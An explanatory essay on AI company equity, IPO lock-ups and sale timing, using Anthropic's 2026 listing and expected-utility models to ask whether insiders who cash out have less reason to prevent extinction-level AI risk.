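# Personal equity stakes and extinction-level AI risk

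## What AI company insiders own and when they can sell it

Companies that build advanced AI pay their people partly in equity stakes, which are shares, options or promised shares in the company a person works for or founded. Some of these stakes have grown into fortunes. Many holders believe the technology could do enormous harm. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading developers, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

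People inside and outside the industry worry that an insider who expects to sell soon may care too little about harm that comes later. A common reply is that money is useless to anyone in a world that AI has destroyed, so the date of a sale cannot matter to someone deciding whether to prevent that. Both arguments depend on what insiders own and how soon they can sell it.

### From grant to sale

An engineer who joins a private AI company in November 2023 might receive options on 48,000 shares on top of her salary. Each option gives her the right to buy one share later at an exercise price, which the company fixes on the day of the grant. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) gives $2.91 as the average exercise price of outstanding options at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. If her exercise price is also $2.91 and the shares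 one day trade at $83, each option lets her pay $2.91 for a share worth $83. If the shares never rise above $2.91, the options are worthless and she has lost only the pay she might have negotiated instead.

Her options vest, meaning that they become hers in instalments as she keeps working there. A common American schedule runs four years, with a quarter vesting on the first anniversary and the rest month by month. She therefore gets 12,000 options in November 2024 and 1,000 a month after that. If she left after thirty months, she would keep 30,000 and the other 18,000 would lapse.

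An employee who joins later may receive restricted stock units instead. For each unit, the company promises to give the employee one share once they meet the vesting conditions. The employee pays no exercise price, so a unit is worth something even if the share price falls after the grant.

Vested shares in a private company are hard to sell, because they trade on no exchange and the company usually restricts who may buy them. The engineer's main chance to sell is a tender offer, an organised sale in which staff sell shares to investors or back to the company. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares to investors at a price that valued the company at $500 billion, CNBC reported. If the engineer sells 6,000 shares in a tender offer, she has cashed out that part of her stake, which means she has turned it into money whose value does not depend on the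 company.

In November 2026 her company lists on a stock exchange through an initial public offering (IPO). The public can now trade the shares freely, but she mostly cannot, because she has signed a lock-up agreement, which bars insiders from selling some or all of their shares for a period after the listing. The banks that run an IPO want a lock-up so that a rush of insider sales does not sink the price in the first weeks. Securities law can impose its own waiting periods. According to *Shares eligible for future sale*, the law firm Cooley's model text for a prospectus (the document that describes an offering to investors), holders of staff shares issued under an exemption called Rule 701 must wait 90 days before they sell under that rule.

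By the time of the listing, 36,000 of her options have vested and 12,000 have not. She has already exercised 6,000 of the vested options and sold the shares, which leaves 30,000. Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) describes a lock-up that lets Anthropic's staff sell 10% from the first trade and another 35% after the annual results. If her company used the same terms for her vested holding, she could sell 3,000 shares at once, 10,500 some months later, and the remaining 16,500 in stages after that. At $83 a share, the first 3,000 would bring in $249,000, less the $8,730 cost of exercising the options and whatever she owes in tax.

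Her last options vest in November 2027. Her financial horizon is the date after which her wealth no longer depends on how the company fares. Even if she sells at every opportunity, that date is about a year after the listing. In practice, though, a horizon is rarely a single day. She will have most of the money well before then, and her interest in the company's future shrinks with each sale.

### The scale of the holdings at Anthropic

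Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on November 19, 2026, after the largest IPO on record. Investors paid $83 a share for 1.127 billion shares, or about $93.5 billion before fees. Anthropic (2026) put its own share of the proceeds at about $91.6 billion and the number of shares sold by existing holders at 23,648,646. According to Novaknown, each of the seven founders sold 3,378,378 shares. Those sales add up to exactly 23,648,646, so the founders sold all the insider shares in the offering itself.

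Each Anthropic founder received about $280 million from selling shares. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*, found that each founder still held between 237 million and 241 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the price of roughly $85 the day after the debut. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, sold about 1.4% of his shares. All seven founders have pledged to give 80% of their equity to philanthropic causes. The pledges are not legally binding, and a founder who honours one would still keep about $4 billion at that price.

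The sale did not reduce the founders' control either. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company organised by the founders holds a single special share that carries 50.1% of the shareholders' votes on general matters and no claim on Anthropic's profits. A trust with no financial interest in Anthropic elects a majority of the board through another class of stock.

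The staff's holdings are larger in total. EconoTimes, citing the final prospectus, reported about 1.774 billion shares under outstanding options and about 1.027 billion under restricted stock units. At $83 a share, these total about $232.5 billion, an average of about $43.9 million for each of the approximately 5,300 employees Anthropic had at the end of September.

That $232.5 billion does not subtract what staff must pay to exercise their options. At an average of $2.91 a share, exercising them would cost about $5.2 billion, leaving roughly $227 billion before tax. The difference is small because most of the options were granted when the shares were cheap, or at least have exercise prices that low. Vesting matters much more, because about $85 billion of the total is stock units whose holders had not yet met the service condition on the day trading began. The prospectus gives only totals,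 so the average holding does not show how much any particular employee has. Someone who joined in 2021 presumably holds many times as much as someone who joined last summer. The $232.5 billion also excludes any shares that staff already owned outright.

MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) sets out when insiders can sell their shares. On the first trading day, current and former employees, consultants, and non-founder directors and officers could sell up to 315 million shares, worth about $26 billion at the offering price, or some thirteen times what the founders sold. Four more releases, on December 15, January 5, January 19 and February 2, make up to 1.3 billion shares available for sale, many of them held by outside investors. Another 1.7 billion follow on the second full trading day after Anthropic reports its 2026 results. Further releases come about two weeks apart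 after each earnings report until no restrictions remain. The founders must wait longer. According to Novaknown, their first release comes about 180 days after the debut, when each may sell 29% of their remaining shares. At $83 a share, that would be about $5.7 billion per founder, twenty times what each made by selling at the offering.

Investors traded 857 million shares on the first day, but outsiders cannot tell how many staff used that day's allowance to sell, because ordinary employees do not have to report their trades. Directors and senior officers must report theirs, and as of November 26 none of Anthropic's had reported an open-market sale.

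Staggered lock-ups like this may be becoming normal for very large listings. SpaceX, which went public in June 2026, has one that runs to mid-2027, according to Reuters' *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*. According to the same report, Anthropic is considering a rule that ordinary staff sell only through trading plans that fix the terms of sales in advance, rather than in the usual windows after each earnings report. Such a rule would make it harder for employees to sell soon after learning something alarming, but it would not by itself lengthen anyone's time horizon.

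In the first week of trading, the shares fell from an opening price of $111.50 on November 19 to a close of $81.91 on November 24. Each founder's remaining stake lost about $7 billion on paper, but the fall did not affect the $280 million each had already taken in cash.

### The worry about selling early

Short-termism means giving up larger later benefits, or accepting larger later harms, for gains that arrive before one's time horizon ends. The ordinary worry about AI insiders is that an equity holder who sells next year gains from haste this year and avoids the later loss.

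In a hypothetical example, a company can either release a new model now, skipping half of the planned safety tests, or finish the tests and release it in the spring. The early release wins customers and raises the share price by 10%, but skipping the tests leaves a 30% chance that something goes badly wrong in three years and cuts the price by 60%. Two employees each own shares worth $1 million.

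The employee who sells next year collects $1.1 million, which is $100,000 more than if the company had not rushed. The employee who must hold for five years has a 70% chance of keeping $1.1 million and a 30% chance of ending with $440,000. The expected value is $902,000, which is $98,000 less than if the company had not rushed. Both employees own the same shares and know the same facts, but the first can expect to gain financially from the rush and the second to lose, only because they can sell at different times.

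In the example, if investors knew about the skipped tests and priced the risk correctly, they would pay the first employee about $902,000 rather than $1.1 million, so selling early would not avoid the loss. The worry therefore applies only if insiders know more than the market does or the market underprices the danger. Both are plausible at a company whose most important safety information is in internal test results. The employee must also have some influence over the release, which a founder has and a junior engineer mostly lacks.

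Whether the timing of a sale matters is a separate question from whether the size of the stake matters. The two employees differ only in when they sell. If the early seller held $10 million of shares, the reward for haste would rise from $100,000 to $1 million, with no change in the date of sale. Anthropic's founders have sold a small fraction of their holdings and cannot sell more for months, so their horizons are long compared with their staff's. Their stakes are also hundreds of times the average employee's. The founders' position should therefore reassure someone who worries only about early selling, but not someone who worries about the size of fortunes.

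### Three kinds of outcome

In the example, something goes wrong three years later, and the only apparent effect is a 60% fall in the share price. Accidents with powerful AI could vary widely, and how much a past sale is worth to the seller depends on which kind occurs.

In a firm-level disaster, liability, scandal or collapse destroys much of the company's value, but the world goes on. For example, a model might leak the records of millions of customers, or a court might award damages larger than the company can pay. Insiders who kept their shares could lose everything the shares were worth, though ordinarily no more than that. Anyone who had already sold at $83 would still have that money, and it would buy as much as it did before the disaster.

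Alternatively, society could be badly harmed while wealth survives. For example, criminals might use a model to help make a pathogen that kills tens of millions of people, or a cyberattack might shut down power grids and start a long depression. Banks and courts would still work, at least in some places and for some people. The company's shares might be worthless, or they might hold up surprisingly well if nobody can trace the harm back to it. Money in the bank would still buy food, medicine and perhaps a house far from the trouble, but it would not make the seller safe from the pathogen.

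The most extreme outcome is an extinction-level catastrophe, which kills everyone or leaves everyone so poor that no financial claim keeps its value. In the second case, people survive, but there is nothing left to buy or nobody left to enforce a debt or a title deed. A catastrophe that ruins most people but leaves a few with their fortunes belongs instead with the cases in which wealth survives, however terrible it is for everyone else.

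The calculation for the two employees assumed that the company runs into trouble but money from selling shares can still buy things. Does the worry about early selling apply only to such outcomes, or also to those in which society is badly harmed and those in which everyone is killed or ruined?

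## The argument that selling shares changes nothing if everyone dies

Suppose that, in the example of the two employees, skipping the safety tests still raises the share price by 10% but now leaves a 30% chance that the model kills everyone in three years. The employee who sells next year gets $1.1 million in cash, the one who must hold for five years gets $1.1 million in shares, and both face a 30% chance of dying. If the company had finished the tests, each would have had $1 million and no such risk. Selling early could protect an employee from a fall in the share price, but it would not reduce her risk of dying.

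An insider who expects a lawsuit or a scandal can pass the loss on to whoever buys her shares. Selling does not protect her from extinction, because she faces that risk whether or not she owns stock, as do her children and friends. The argument therefore only requires that insiders want to live, not that they are altruistic or even honest.

### What a sale changes

Economists often compare risky choices by expected utility. They give each outcome a number for how good it would be for the person (its utility), multiply that number by the outcome's probability, and add up the results.

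Suppose an insider has cash C and a stake that will be worth V if her company succeeds. The company succeeds with probability s. With probability f it fails, which makes the shares worthless but leaves the world intact. With probability x everyone dies. Write u(W) for the utility of living with wealth W, and D for the utility of extinction. While she holds the stake, her expected utility is

s × u(C + V) + f × u(C) + x × D

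If she sells the stake for a price P, she has C + P whether or not the company later fails, so her expected utility becomes

s × u(C + P) + f × u(C + P) + x × D

If a safety measure lowers x and raises s by the same amount, then for each unit of probability moved she gains u(C + V) − D if she still holds the stake and u(C + P) − D if she has sold it. If she sold for the full value, P equals V and the two gains are equal. If a measure instead lowers f and raises s by the same amount, she gains u(C + V) − u(C) per unit if she holds the stake and nothing if she has sold it. Selling therefore removes her financial reason to prevent the company's failure, but not her reason to prevent extinction.

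Suppose she has $1 million in cash and a $44 million stake, about the average holding at Anthropic. Suppose also that her utility is zero if she dies and otherwise equals the natural logarithm of her wealth in units of $10,000, so each doubling of wealth adds about 0.7 units.

| | Stake held | Stake sold for $44 million |
|---|---|---|
| Company succeeds | $45 million, 8.41 units | $45 million, 8.41 units |
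| Company fails | $1 million, 4.61 units | $45 million, 8.41 units |
| Everyone dies | 0 units | 0 units |
| Gain if success replaces extinction | 8.41 units | 8.41 units |
| Gain if success replaces company failure | 3.81 units | 0 units |

A safety measure that cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth 0.084 units to her both before and after the sale. A measure that cut the risk of company failure by one percentage point would be worth 0.038 units before the sale and nothing after it.

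The exact match in the table depends on her getting the full $44 million. If buyers thought the company had a 20% chance of failing in a world that survives, a fair price would be $35.2 million. She would then have $36.2 million after the sale, and survival would be worth 8.19 units to her. If she kept the shares, she would bear the 20% risk herself, and survival would be worth 7.65 units on average. On these figures, a fair sale slightly increases what she has to lose from extinction, because it ensures that she will be rich if she survives.

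The zero point affects the size of the two gains but not the comparison between them. Treating death as no worse than living on $10,000 is arbitrary, and a parent might rate extinction far lower. But D enters both formulas in the same way, so changing it moves both gains by the same amount. D can also stand for destitution in a world where everyone is ruined, since cash would then be as worthless as shares.

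Her incentive may still be too weak, because she counts only her own life and perhaps her family's, while any precaution would also benefit billions of other people. She may therefore take much less care than they would want. A junior engineer whose work changes the risk by one in a million has a selfish reason to be careful worth 0.0000084 units, which the boredom of an afternoon of extra testing could outweigh. These are serious weaknesses in relying on self-interest, but selling shares does not cause them. The example also leaves out what she would give up by taking precautions, and therefore how much risk a larger fortune could tempt her to accept.

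### Betting on the end of the world

Bets on the end of the world have the same problem. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan bet against Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky could never have collected his winnings from an ordinary bet, so Caplan paid him $100 up front, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030.

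The bet works like a loan that Yudkowsky doesn't have to repay if the world ends. If both men live and Yudkowsky pays, Caplan earns about 5.5% a year above inflation. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky comes out ahead on average if the chance of doom by 2030 is above 50%. If he discounts the repayment at 2% a year, the threshold falls to about 35%. But even if he is right about AI, he gains only from what he does with the $100 while he is alive.

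The economist Tyler Cowen has asked people who predict an AI catastrophe whether they are "short the market". To short a share is to borrow it, sell it, and hope to buy it back for less before returning it. People who believe a company is about to collapse often bet against it, so the question has some force. But suppose someone shorts $100,000 of technology shares, prices climb for five years, and then everyone dies. She spends those years paying fees and covering losses, and she dies before she can profit from the final fall to zero.

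A short seller who expects extinction profits only if other investors become frightened while there is still time to buy the shares back and spend the money. Cowen's question about shorting the market is therefore a fair test of sincerity for someone who expects a gradual disaster, with prices falling along the way. Someone who expects a boom followed by sudden death can sincerely believe it without shorting the market. Taking out a thirty-year loan and spending the money now would suit that belief better, although it would be ruinous if the belief were wrong.

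The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) make the same point more formally in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. They distinguish extinction from lesser disasters that hurt shares more than bonds. In an extinction, both return −100%, so the risk of it gives nobody a reason to prefer one to the other.

Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, derive a related result about prices. Suppose a bond will pay $100 in ten years and a share will pay $200 on the same day. If people put no value on payments after their own extinction, a 10% chance of extinction before then takes 10% off the value of each, so the share still costs twice as much as the bond. More generally, the ratio between the prices of two assets that pay on the same date depends only on what investors expect if they survive.

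The result helps to explain an odd feature of Anthropic's stock market listing. A company that sells shares to the public must tell investors what could go wrong. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing contained 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's when it went public. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the filing's reference to "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and gives Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity.

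Investors usually pay less for a share when the company lists a risk. A buyer who fears a lawsuit might offer $75 instead of $83, and if the lawsuit never comes, the $8 she saved is her reward for taking the chance. A discount can't compensate her for the risk of extinction, because she would lose the $8 along with everything else, and she faces the same danger if she never buys a share. Investors who bid Anthropic's shares above the offering price on the first day may therefore have dismissed the warning or fully believed it, and the price isn't evidence either way.

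Many of the other dangers in the filing can affect the share price, because investors would be alive to suffer the loss. Anthropic said that its models might advance faster than its safety measures. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the consequences Anthropic listed were safety incidents, regulatory intervention and damage to its reputation. Nolan quoted a further warning that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. That warning is also mostly about disasters that people survive, since someone must be alive to make an insurance claim.

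Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the company wrote so much about dangers to shareholders and so little about dangers to everyone else. Most risks affect these groups differently, but extinction would kill them all, and owning shares would make no difference to how badly a person fared.

### Spending the money first

Andrews and Farboodi's result about prices applies to assets that pay on the same date. An insider who sells shares today trades a claim on future payoffs for money she can spend now, and she benefits from whatever she spends before a catastrophe. The three-outcome calculation left out this benefit because it assumed she would spend everything after learning which outcome had occurred.

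In a two-period version, the same insider faces a 10% chance that everyone dies between the periods. She gets utility from what she spends in each period, on the same logarithmic scale, and money earns no interest. If she cannot sell until the second period, she spends her $1 million of cash in the first and has $44 million for the second if she lives. Survival is then worth 8.39 units to her. If she can sell at the start, she does best to spend $23.7 million in the first period and keep $21.3 million for the second. Survival is then worth 7.66 units, about 9% less. If the chance of extinction were 50%, she would spend $30 million in the first period and survival would be worth 7.31 units, about 13% less than if she could not sell early.

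So the date of sale does make some difference. An early seller can enjoy more of her fortune before the danger arrives, which leaves her with less to look forward to. But most of the difference has little to do with the danger. Even without it, she would want to spread the money over her life and would keep only $22.5 million for the second period. In every version, survival is worth far more to her than anything she could gain by moving money between periods.

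In the example, fear of extinction is also a reason to sell early. Being able to sell at the start is worth 2.4 units to her when there is no danger and 2.9 units when the chance of extinction is 50%. An early sale is therefore poor evidence that an insider does not care about catastrophe, since someone who thinks catastrophe is likely has more reason to sell.

The motive to sell is strongest for employees whose wealth is nearly all in shares. An Anthropic founder who has just received $280 million can already buy almost anything a person could want in the next ten years, and selling another billion dollars of shares would add little comfort. But the founders have also pledged most of their equity to philanthropy, and a donor who fears extinction has a better reason than comfort to sell soon, because safety research must be funded before the catastrophe it is supposed to prevent.

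Some forecasts of advanced AI give people a reason to hold their shares rather than sell. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that save more because their share of the gains from AI will depend on how much they own when it arrives. An insider who thinks AI might kill her but might also make shareholders immensely rich has reasons both to sell and to hold, so her choice reveals little about either belief.

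### Does danger make people careless of it?

Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that extinction risk makes people less willing to invest in preventing extinction. This could happen if the risk makes people spend sooner, because most of the benefit of prevention comes later.

In their model, everyone faces a constant chance M each year that humanity goes extinct and, if it does not, a constant chance m of dying individually. People have no other reason to prefer the present to the future. A selfish person therefore multiplies the utility of next year's spending by (1 − M) × (1 − m), the chance of being alive to enjoy it, and by the same factor again for each further year. If both risks are 1%, spending thirty years from now counts about 55% as much as spending today. Without the risk of extinction, it would count about 74% as much.

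The two risks work in the same way for a selfish person, but not for someone who cares about her descendants as much as about herself. If births exactly replace deaths, her family carries on after she dies, so m drops out. Extinction would kill her descendants too, so M remains and the yearly factor is 1 − M. In the same example, her family's spending in thirty years counts for about 74% as much as its spending today, whereas without extinction risk it would count in full. Growiec and Prettner get the same factor, at least in the long run, for a society that weighs the welfare of all its members.

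They conclude that a greater danger of extinction weakens the incentive to prevent it. Their equations contain no choice about prevention, so the conclusion rests on a verbal argument that impatient people invest less. A simple extension of the model supports it. If the risk is M every year, a family can expect to last 1/M years. Cutting the yearly risk from 10% to 9% raises that from 10 years to about 11, while cutting it from 2% to 1% raises it from 50 years to 100. A cut of one percentage point therefore adds far more expected years when little risk remains afterwards.

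The paradox arises only because the danger returns every year. Many people who fear AI instead imagine a single dangerous period in which humanity either learns to control systems more capable than itself or fails to. If the danger comes only once, the paradox disappears, because cutting the risk from 50% to 49% saves exactly as much of the future as cutting it from 10% to 9%.

Growiec and Prettner allow one exception. If people believe that a measure will lower the risk, they can approve it and also become more patient, because they expect a longer future. This exception probably covers most of the decisions that matter here, since the purpose of any safety measure is to lower the risk. An AI executive who decides whether to delay a dangerous release is choosing the level of risk, whereas a household that reads about the danger in a newspaper can only adjust to it.

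In their earlier paper, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner found that society spends far too little on AI safety even if utility is logarithmic, as in the insider example. Their results are extremely sensitive to how much people dislike risk. Together, the two papers suggest that fear of extinction can make people impatient without making prevention a bad investment. Neither implies that a seller has less reason than a holder to prevent extinction, except for the modest effect of having already spent some of the money.

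### Evidence from saving

The Cold War is the nearest thing to a historical test of whether people who expect catastrophe stop providing for the future. *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (Slemrod, 1990) compared nineteen rich countries between 1981 and 1984. After controlling for other influences on saving, it found that people saved less in countries where more of them thought a world war likely. Slemrod estimated that a 10 percent increase in the share of people who expected war was associated with a fall of 4.1 percentage points in the private saving rate.

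That is a very large effect, perhaps too large to believe. With nineteen countries, a few unusual ones could produce most of the pattern. Countries that differ in their fear of war also differ in their pensions, taxes and recent history, and Slemrod could control for only some of these differences.

Russett and Slemrod, in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, used telephone surveys of individuals from April and October 1990 instead of comparing whole countries. People who said that nuclear war was more likely were less likely to be saving and planned to save less. The relationship remained after the researchers controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological differences. Some unmeasured trait, such as general gloom about the future, could still have made the same people both fearful and careless with money.

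Chow and colleagues review several studies of how individuals respond to their own life expectancy, which come closer to showing cause and effect. When a new AIDS therapy reached different parts of Malawi at different times, people who could expect to live longer saved more and spent more on education. In another study in Malawi, people invested more in crops and livestock after researchers corrected their overly pessimistic beliefs about how long they would live. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life considerably, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

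It is therefore fairly well established that people who expect to die sooner provide less for the future. It is less certain that they respond to the risk of extinction in the same way. In Growiec and Prettner's model, extinction risk should reduce saving at least as much as the risk of one's own death, because it also removes the reason to save for one's children. But most people who feared nuclear war probably imagined survivors, and some may have expected to be among them. The people in all these studies could also do almost nothing about the danger. The studies show how people spend when they are afraid, and an executive who can reduce the risk herself may act quite differently.

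### Evidence from interest rates

If investors in general expected extinction, they would save less, and borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates to attract money. Chow and colleagues therefore propose real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation, as a measure of what markets expect from AI. They start from a standard formula:

real interest rate = impatience + growth in spending ÷ willingness to shift spending over time

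Growth raises the real interest rate because people who expect to be richer see less need to save, and extinction risk raises it by making people more impatient. With impatience at 1% a year and a willingness to shift spending over time of 1, growth of 1% gives a real rate of 2%. If AI raised growth to 30%, the rate would be 31%. A 5% yearly risk of extinction would add about five percentage points.

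To test the link with growth, the economists compared ten-year real interest rates with professional forecasts of growth over the next ten years. They took some of the rates directly from inflation-protected government bonds. For a larger group of countries, they subtracted forecast inflation from the yields on ordinary bonds. They adjusted both sets for the risk of government default. When forecasters raised expected growth by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average, with estimates ranging from 0.2 to 1.0 points. Changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the variation in rates.

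These regressions support the growth part of the theory. Chow and colleagues had no comparable measure of how likely investors thought extinction was, so for the extinction part they relied on the formula and on the studies of saving. In an earlier essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They argued that either AI would not transform the world within that time or markets were badly wrong.

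However, low real rates are weaker evidence about the risk of extinction alone than this suggests. If every investor accepted Amodei's range of 10% to 25% and spread the risk evenly over twenty years, the yearly risk would be between about 0.5% and 1.4%, and real rates should rise by about the same number of percentage points. Inflation and central bank policy can move real rates that far within a year or two, so rates could look much the same whether or not investors shared Amodei's fears.

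Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by Maresca that models an economy in which AI can do most human work. In the model, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, but the interest rate on safe assets falls almost to zero.

Andrews and Farboodi studied bond yields around 30 release dates of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term US yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. The result is statistically significant over windows of fifteen trading days either side of a release, but over thirty days it is no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests.

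Under the simple theory, yields should have risen if investors had read each impressive new model as a step towards extinction. On one reading of the data, the average release lowered investors' estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. That outcome could be either extinction or a world of such plenty that money no longer matters. Andrews and Farboodi also compared ordinary Treasury bonds with inflation-protected ones that pay on the same date. The ratio of their prices moved, which extinction odds alone cannot explain. Investors may have expected slower growth in their own spending, or AI may have shifted wealth towards people who like to hold safe bonds, but the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

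Bond prices reflect the beliefs of millions of investors, few of whom work at AI companies. A more direct test would be to check whether the insiders who think extinction most likely are also the quickest to sell, and whether they take less care after selling. Anyone outside the companies would need records of staff trades to run this test. Even with those records, a researcher would struggle to tell whether an employee sold because she feared extinction, feared a fall in the share price, or wanted to buy a house.

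## The argument that shares reward taking the risk

In the three-outcome calculation, an insider who sells her shares has as much reason to prevent extinction as before, but the precaution in that calculation costs her nothing, and real precautions can be expensive. If a company holds back a model for a year of testing, a rival may take its customers and its shares may never recover. An insider who owns those shares has a reason to release the model, and the reason usually grows with the amount she could make.

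Unlike the worry about early selling, this objection applies no matter when the employees sell. The two who could skip the safety tests must each decide how large a chance of dying to accept for an extra $100,000.

### Why people who dread extinction may add to the risk

Katja Grace argued in *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) that people might release an AI system even if they thought it might kill everyone. The article was written for AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. In its main example, a person must either deploy the largest model so far or try to call off the project. The person thinks there is a 1% chance that this model is the dangerous one. They care a great deal about the future of humanity, but less than ten times as much as they care about their career, which would suffer badly if they called off the project.

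If she values humanity's future at ten careers, a 1% chance of losing it is an expected loss of a tenth of a career, so she deploys the model. If calling off the project would end her career, she would deploy the model even if she valued humanity's future at ninety-nine careers. She cares about extinction, but most of the loss would fall on other people, and she gives their lives less weight than they would.

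The argument works best for small risks. At a 25% risk, the top of Amodei's range, the same person would expect to lose two and a half careers' worth of future, so she would stop. But few people control the whole risk. Grace also imagines someone who can pay $100 for an AI lawyer or $10,000 for a human one. He believes that such systems are gradually disempowering humanity, but his purchase contributes so little to this that he hires the AI and saves $9,900.

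Competition further reduces how much one person adds to the risk. Suppose a model carries a 5% chance of killing everyone, and an insider thinks a rival is 80% likely to release an equally dangerous one if her company does not. Her company's release then adds only one percentage point to the chance of extinction. The rival's staff can reason the same way about her company, so both companies may take a risk that neither would have taken without a rival.

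Grace also expected that in many scenarios decades would pass between the decision and the disaster, leaving time to enjoy the proceeds. That part of the argument is weaker now, since some forecasters describe a transition to superhuman AI that takes less than two years. But the career example does not depend on a delay, because a gamble with a 1% chance of disaster succeeds 99 times in 100, and the winner can then enjoy the money for the rest of her life.

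### How much risk a fortune can buy

The same expected-utility method shows how much risk a given sum could tempt someone to take. Suppose an insider will have wealth A if her company plays safe, and wealth B if it takes a gamble and everyone survives. The gamble adds a probability p that everyone dies, and death has a utility of zero. Playing safe gives her u(A), and the gamble gives her (1 − p) × u(B) on average. She prefers the gamble if

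p < 1 − u(A) ÷ u(B)

The right-hand side is the largest added chance of death she would accept for the money. She compares it with her own estimate of the risk, which her stake may also bias downward.

The answer depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to her. Under logarithmic utility, every doubling of wealth is worth the same. A more curved utility function is 1 − $10,000 ÷ wealth. It can never exceed 1, and someone with $1 million is already at 0.99, so no fortune could improve her life by much more than 1%.

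The table applies both forms to the insider with $1 million in cash and a $44 million stake. In the first three rows, the shares pay only if the company takes the gamble. The last row shows a rich person who could double her money.

| Position | Wealth without the gamble | Wealth if the gamble succeeds | Largest risk, logarithmic | Largest risk, more curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has sold nothing | $1 million | $45 million | 45% | 1% |
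| Has sold half | $23 million | $45 million | 8% | 0.021% |
| Has sold everything | $45 million | $45 million | 0% | 0% |
| Could double a fortune | $45 million | $90 million | 7.6% | 0.011% |

Under logarithmic utility, selling half of her stake cuts the risk she would accept from 45% to 8%, and selling the rest cuts it to zero. Extinction is just as bad for her after the sale, but caution no longer costs her a fortune. Someone who has cashed out may therefore be more careful than someone who has not, contrary to the usual worry. A tender offer that lets insiders sell their shares could make their later decisions safer.

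The benefit begins only once she has sold her shares, because until then she wants a high price on the day of the sale. If rushing a release raises her wealth from $1 million to $1.1 million, she would accept an added 2% chance of death under logarithmic utility and 0.09% under the more curved form. The two employees faced a 30% chance of extinction, so under either form each of them should refuse to rush the release, even from pure self-interest.

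A larger stake does not always lead someone to accept more risk. An employee whose whole wealth is $10 million of shares would gain $1 million from the same 10% rise, ten times as much as her colleague, but under logarithmic utility she would accept only a 1.4% risk for it. This is because the value of the gain depends on its size relative to the wealth she would have without it. Large holdings are most dangerous when nearly all of a person's wealth depends on one decision.

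Anthropic's founders are an extreme case. Under logarithmic utility, a founder with $1 million in cash and $20 billion of shares that would be worthless without the gamble would accept a risk of up to 68%. Selling about 1.4% of the shares would raise the founder's cash to about $280 million and cut that limit by more than half, to 29%. Under the more curved form, the limit after the sale is 0.0035%.

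These figures exaggerate the temptation in most real decisions, because playing safe rarely reduces a stake to zero. If a founder cares only about the $4 billion that would remain after their philanthropic pledges, the limit falls from 29% to 21%. But a donor may find that the tenth billion does nearly as much good as the first, so the prize stays tempting. A donor who gives away billions to help other people presumably also counts their deaths as a loss, which is a strong reason against taking the risk.

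### How quickly money loses its value

The table's two columns could support opposite conclusions about equity. The amounts people pay for safety give some evidence about which column is more realistic. If each of 1,000 people would pay $10,000 to remove a one-in-1,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life, and US agencies use a figure of about $10 million.

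The $10 million policy figure applies only to small risks. Dividing the $44 million stake by it would imply that the insider accepts a 440% chance of death, which is impossible. But the figure can help in choosing between the two forms of utility. To remove a one-in-1,000 risk, someone with $1 million in savings and future pay would give up about $4,600 under logarithmic utility and about $90,000 under the more curved form. The policy figure implies $10,000, which is between the two but closer to the logarithmic result.

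Adding a constant to each form changes how much better it is to be alive than dead, and the right constant makes the form match the policy figure. The largest risk worth taking to go from $1 million to $45 million is then 28% under logarithmic utility and 9% under the more curved form. For a second $45 million, the limits are 4.8% and 0.1%. The first fortune is therefore worth a substantial risk under either form, but the value of a second depends almost entirely on which form is used.

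In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Jones (2023) asked the same question about a whole society. In his model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction, and society chooses how long to run it. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, roughly six times the average person's yearly consumption. That ratio rises as people become richer, because they have more to lose and need extra money less. Society should stop running the AI when the ratio equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk.

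If the risk is 1% a year, society stops when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. Under logarithmic utility, that takes 40 years of rapid growth, which makes people 55 times richer and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. Under utility with the same curvature as 1 − $10,000 ÷ wealth, society stops after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk of extinction is 4%. If the risk is 2% a year, society should not start under either utility function, because a year of life is already worth six years of consumption, above the stopping ratio of five.

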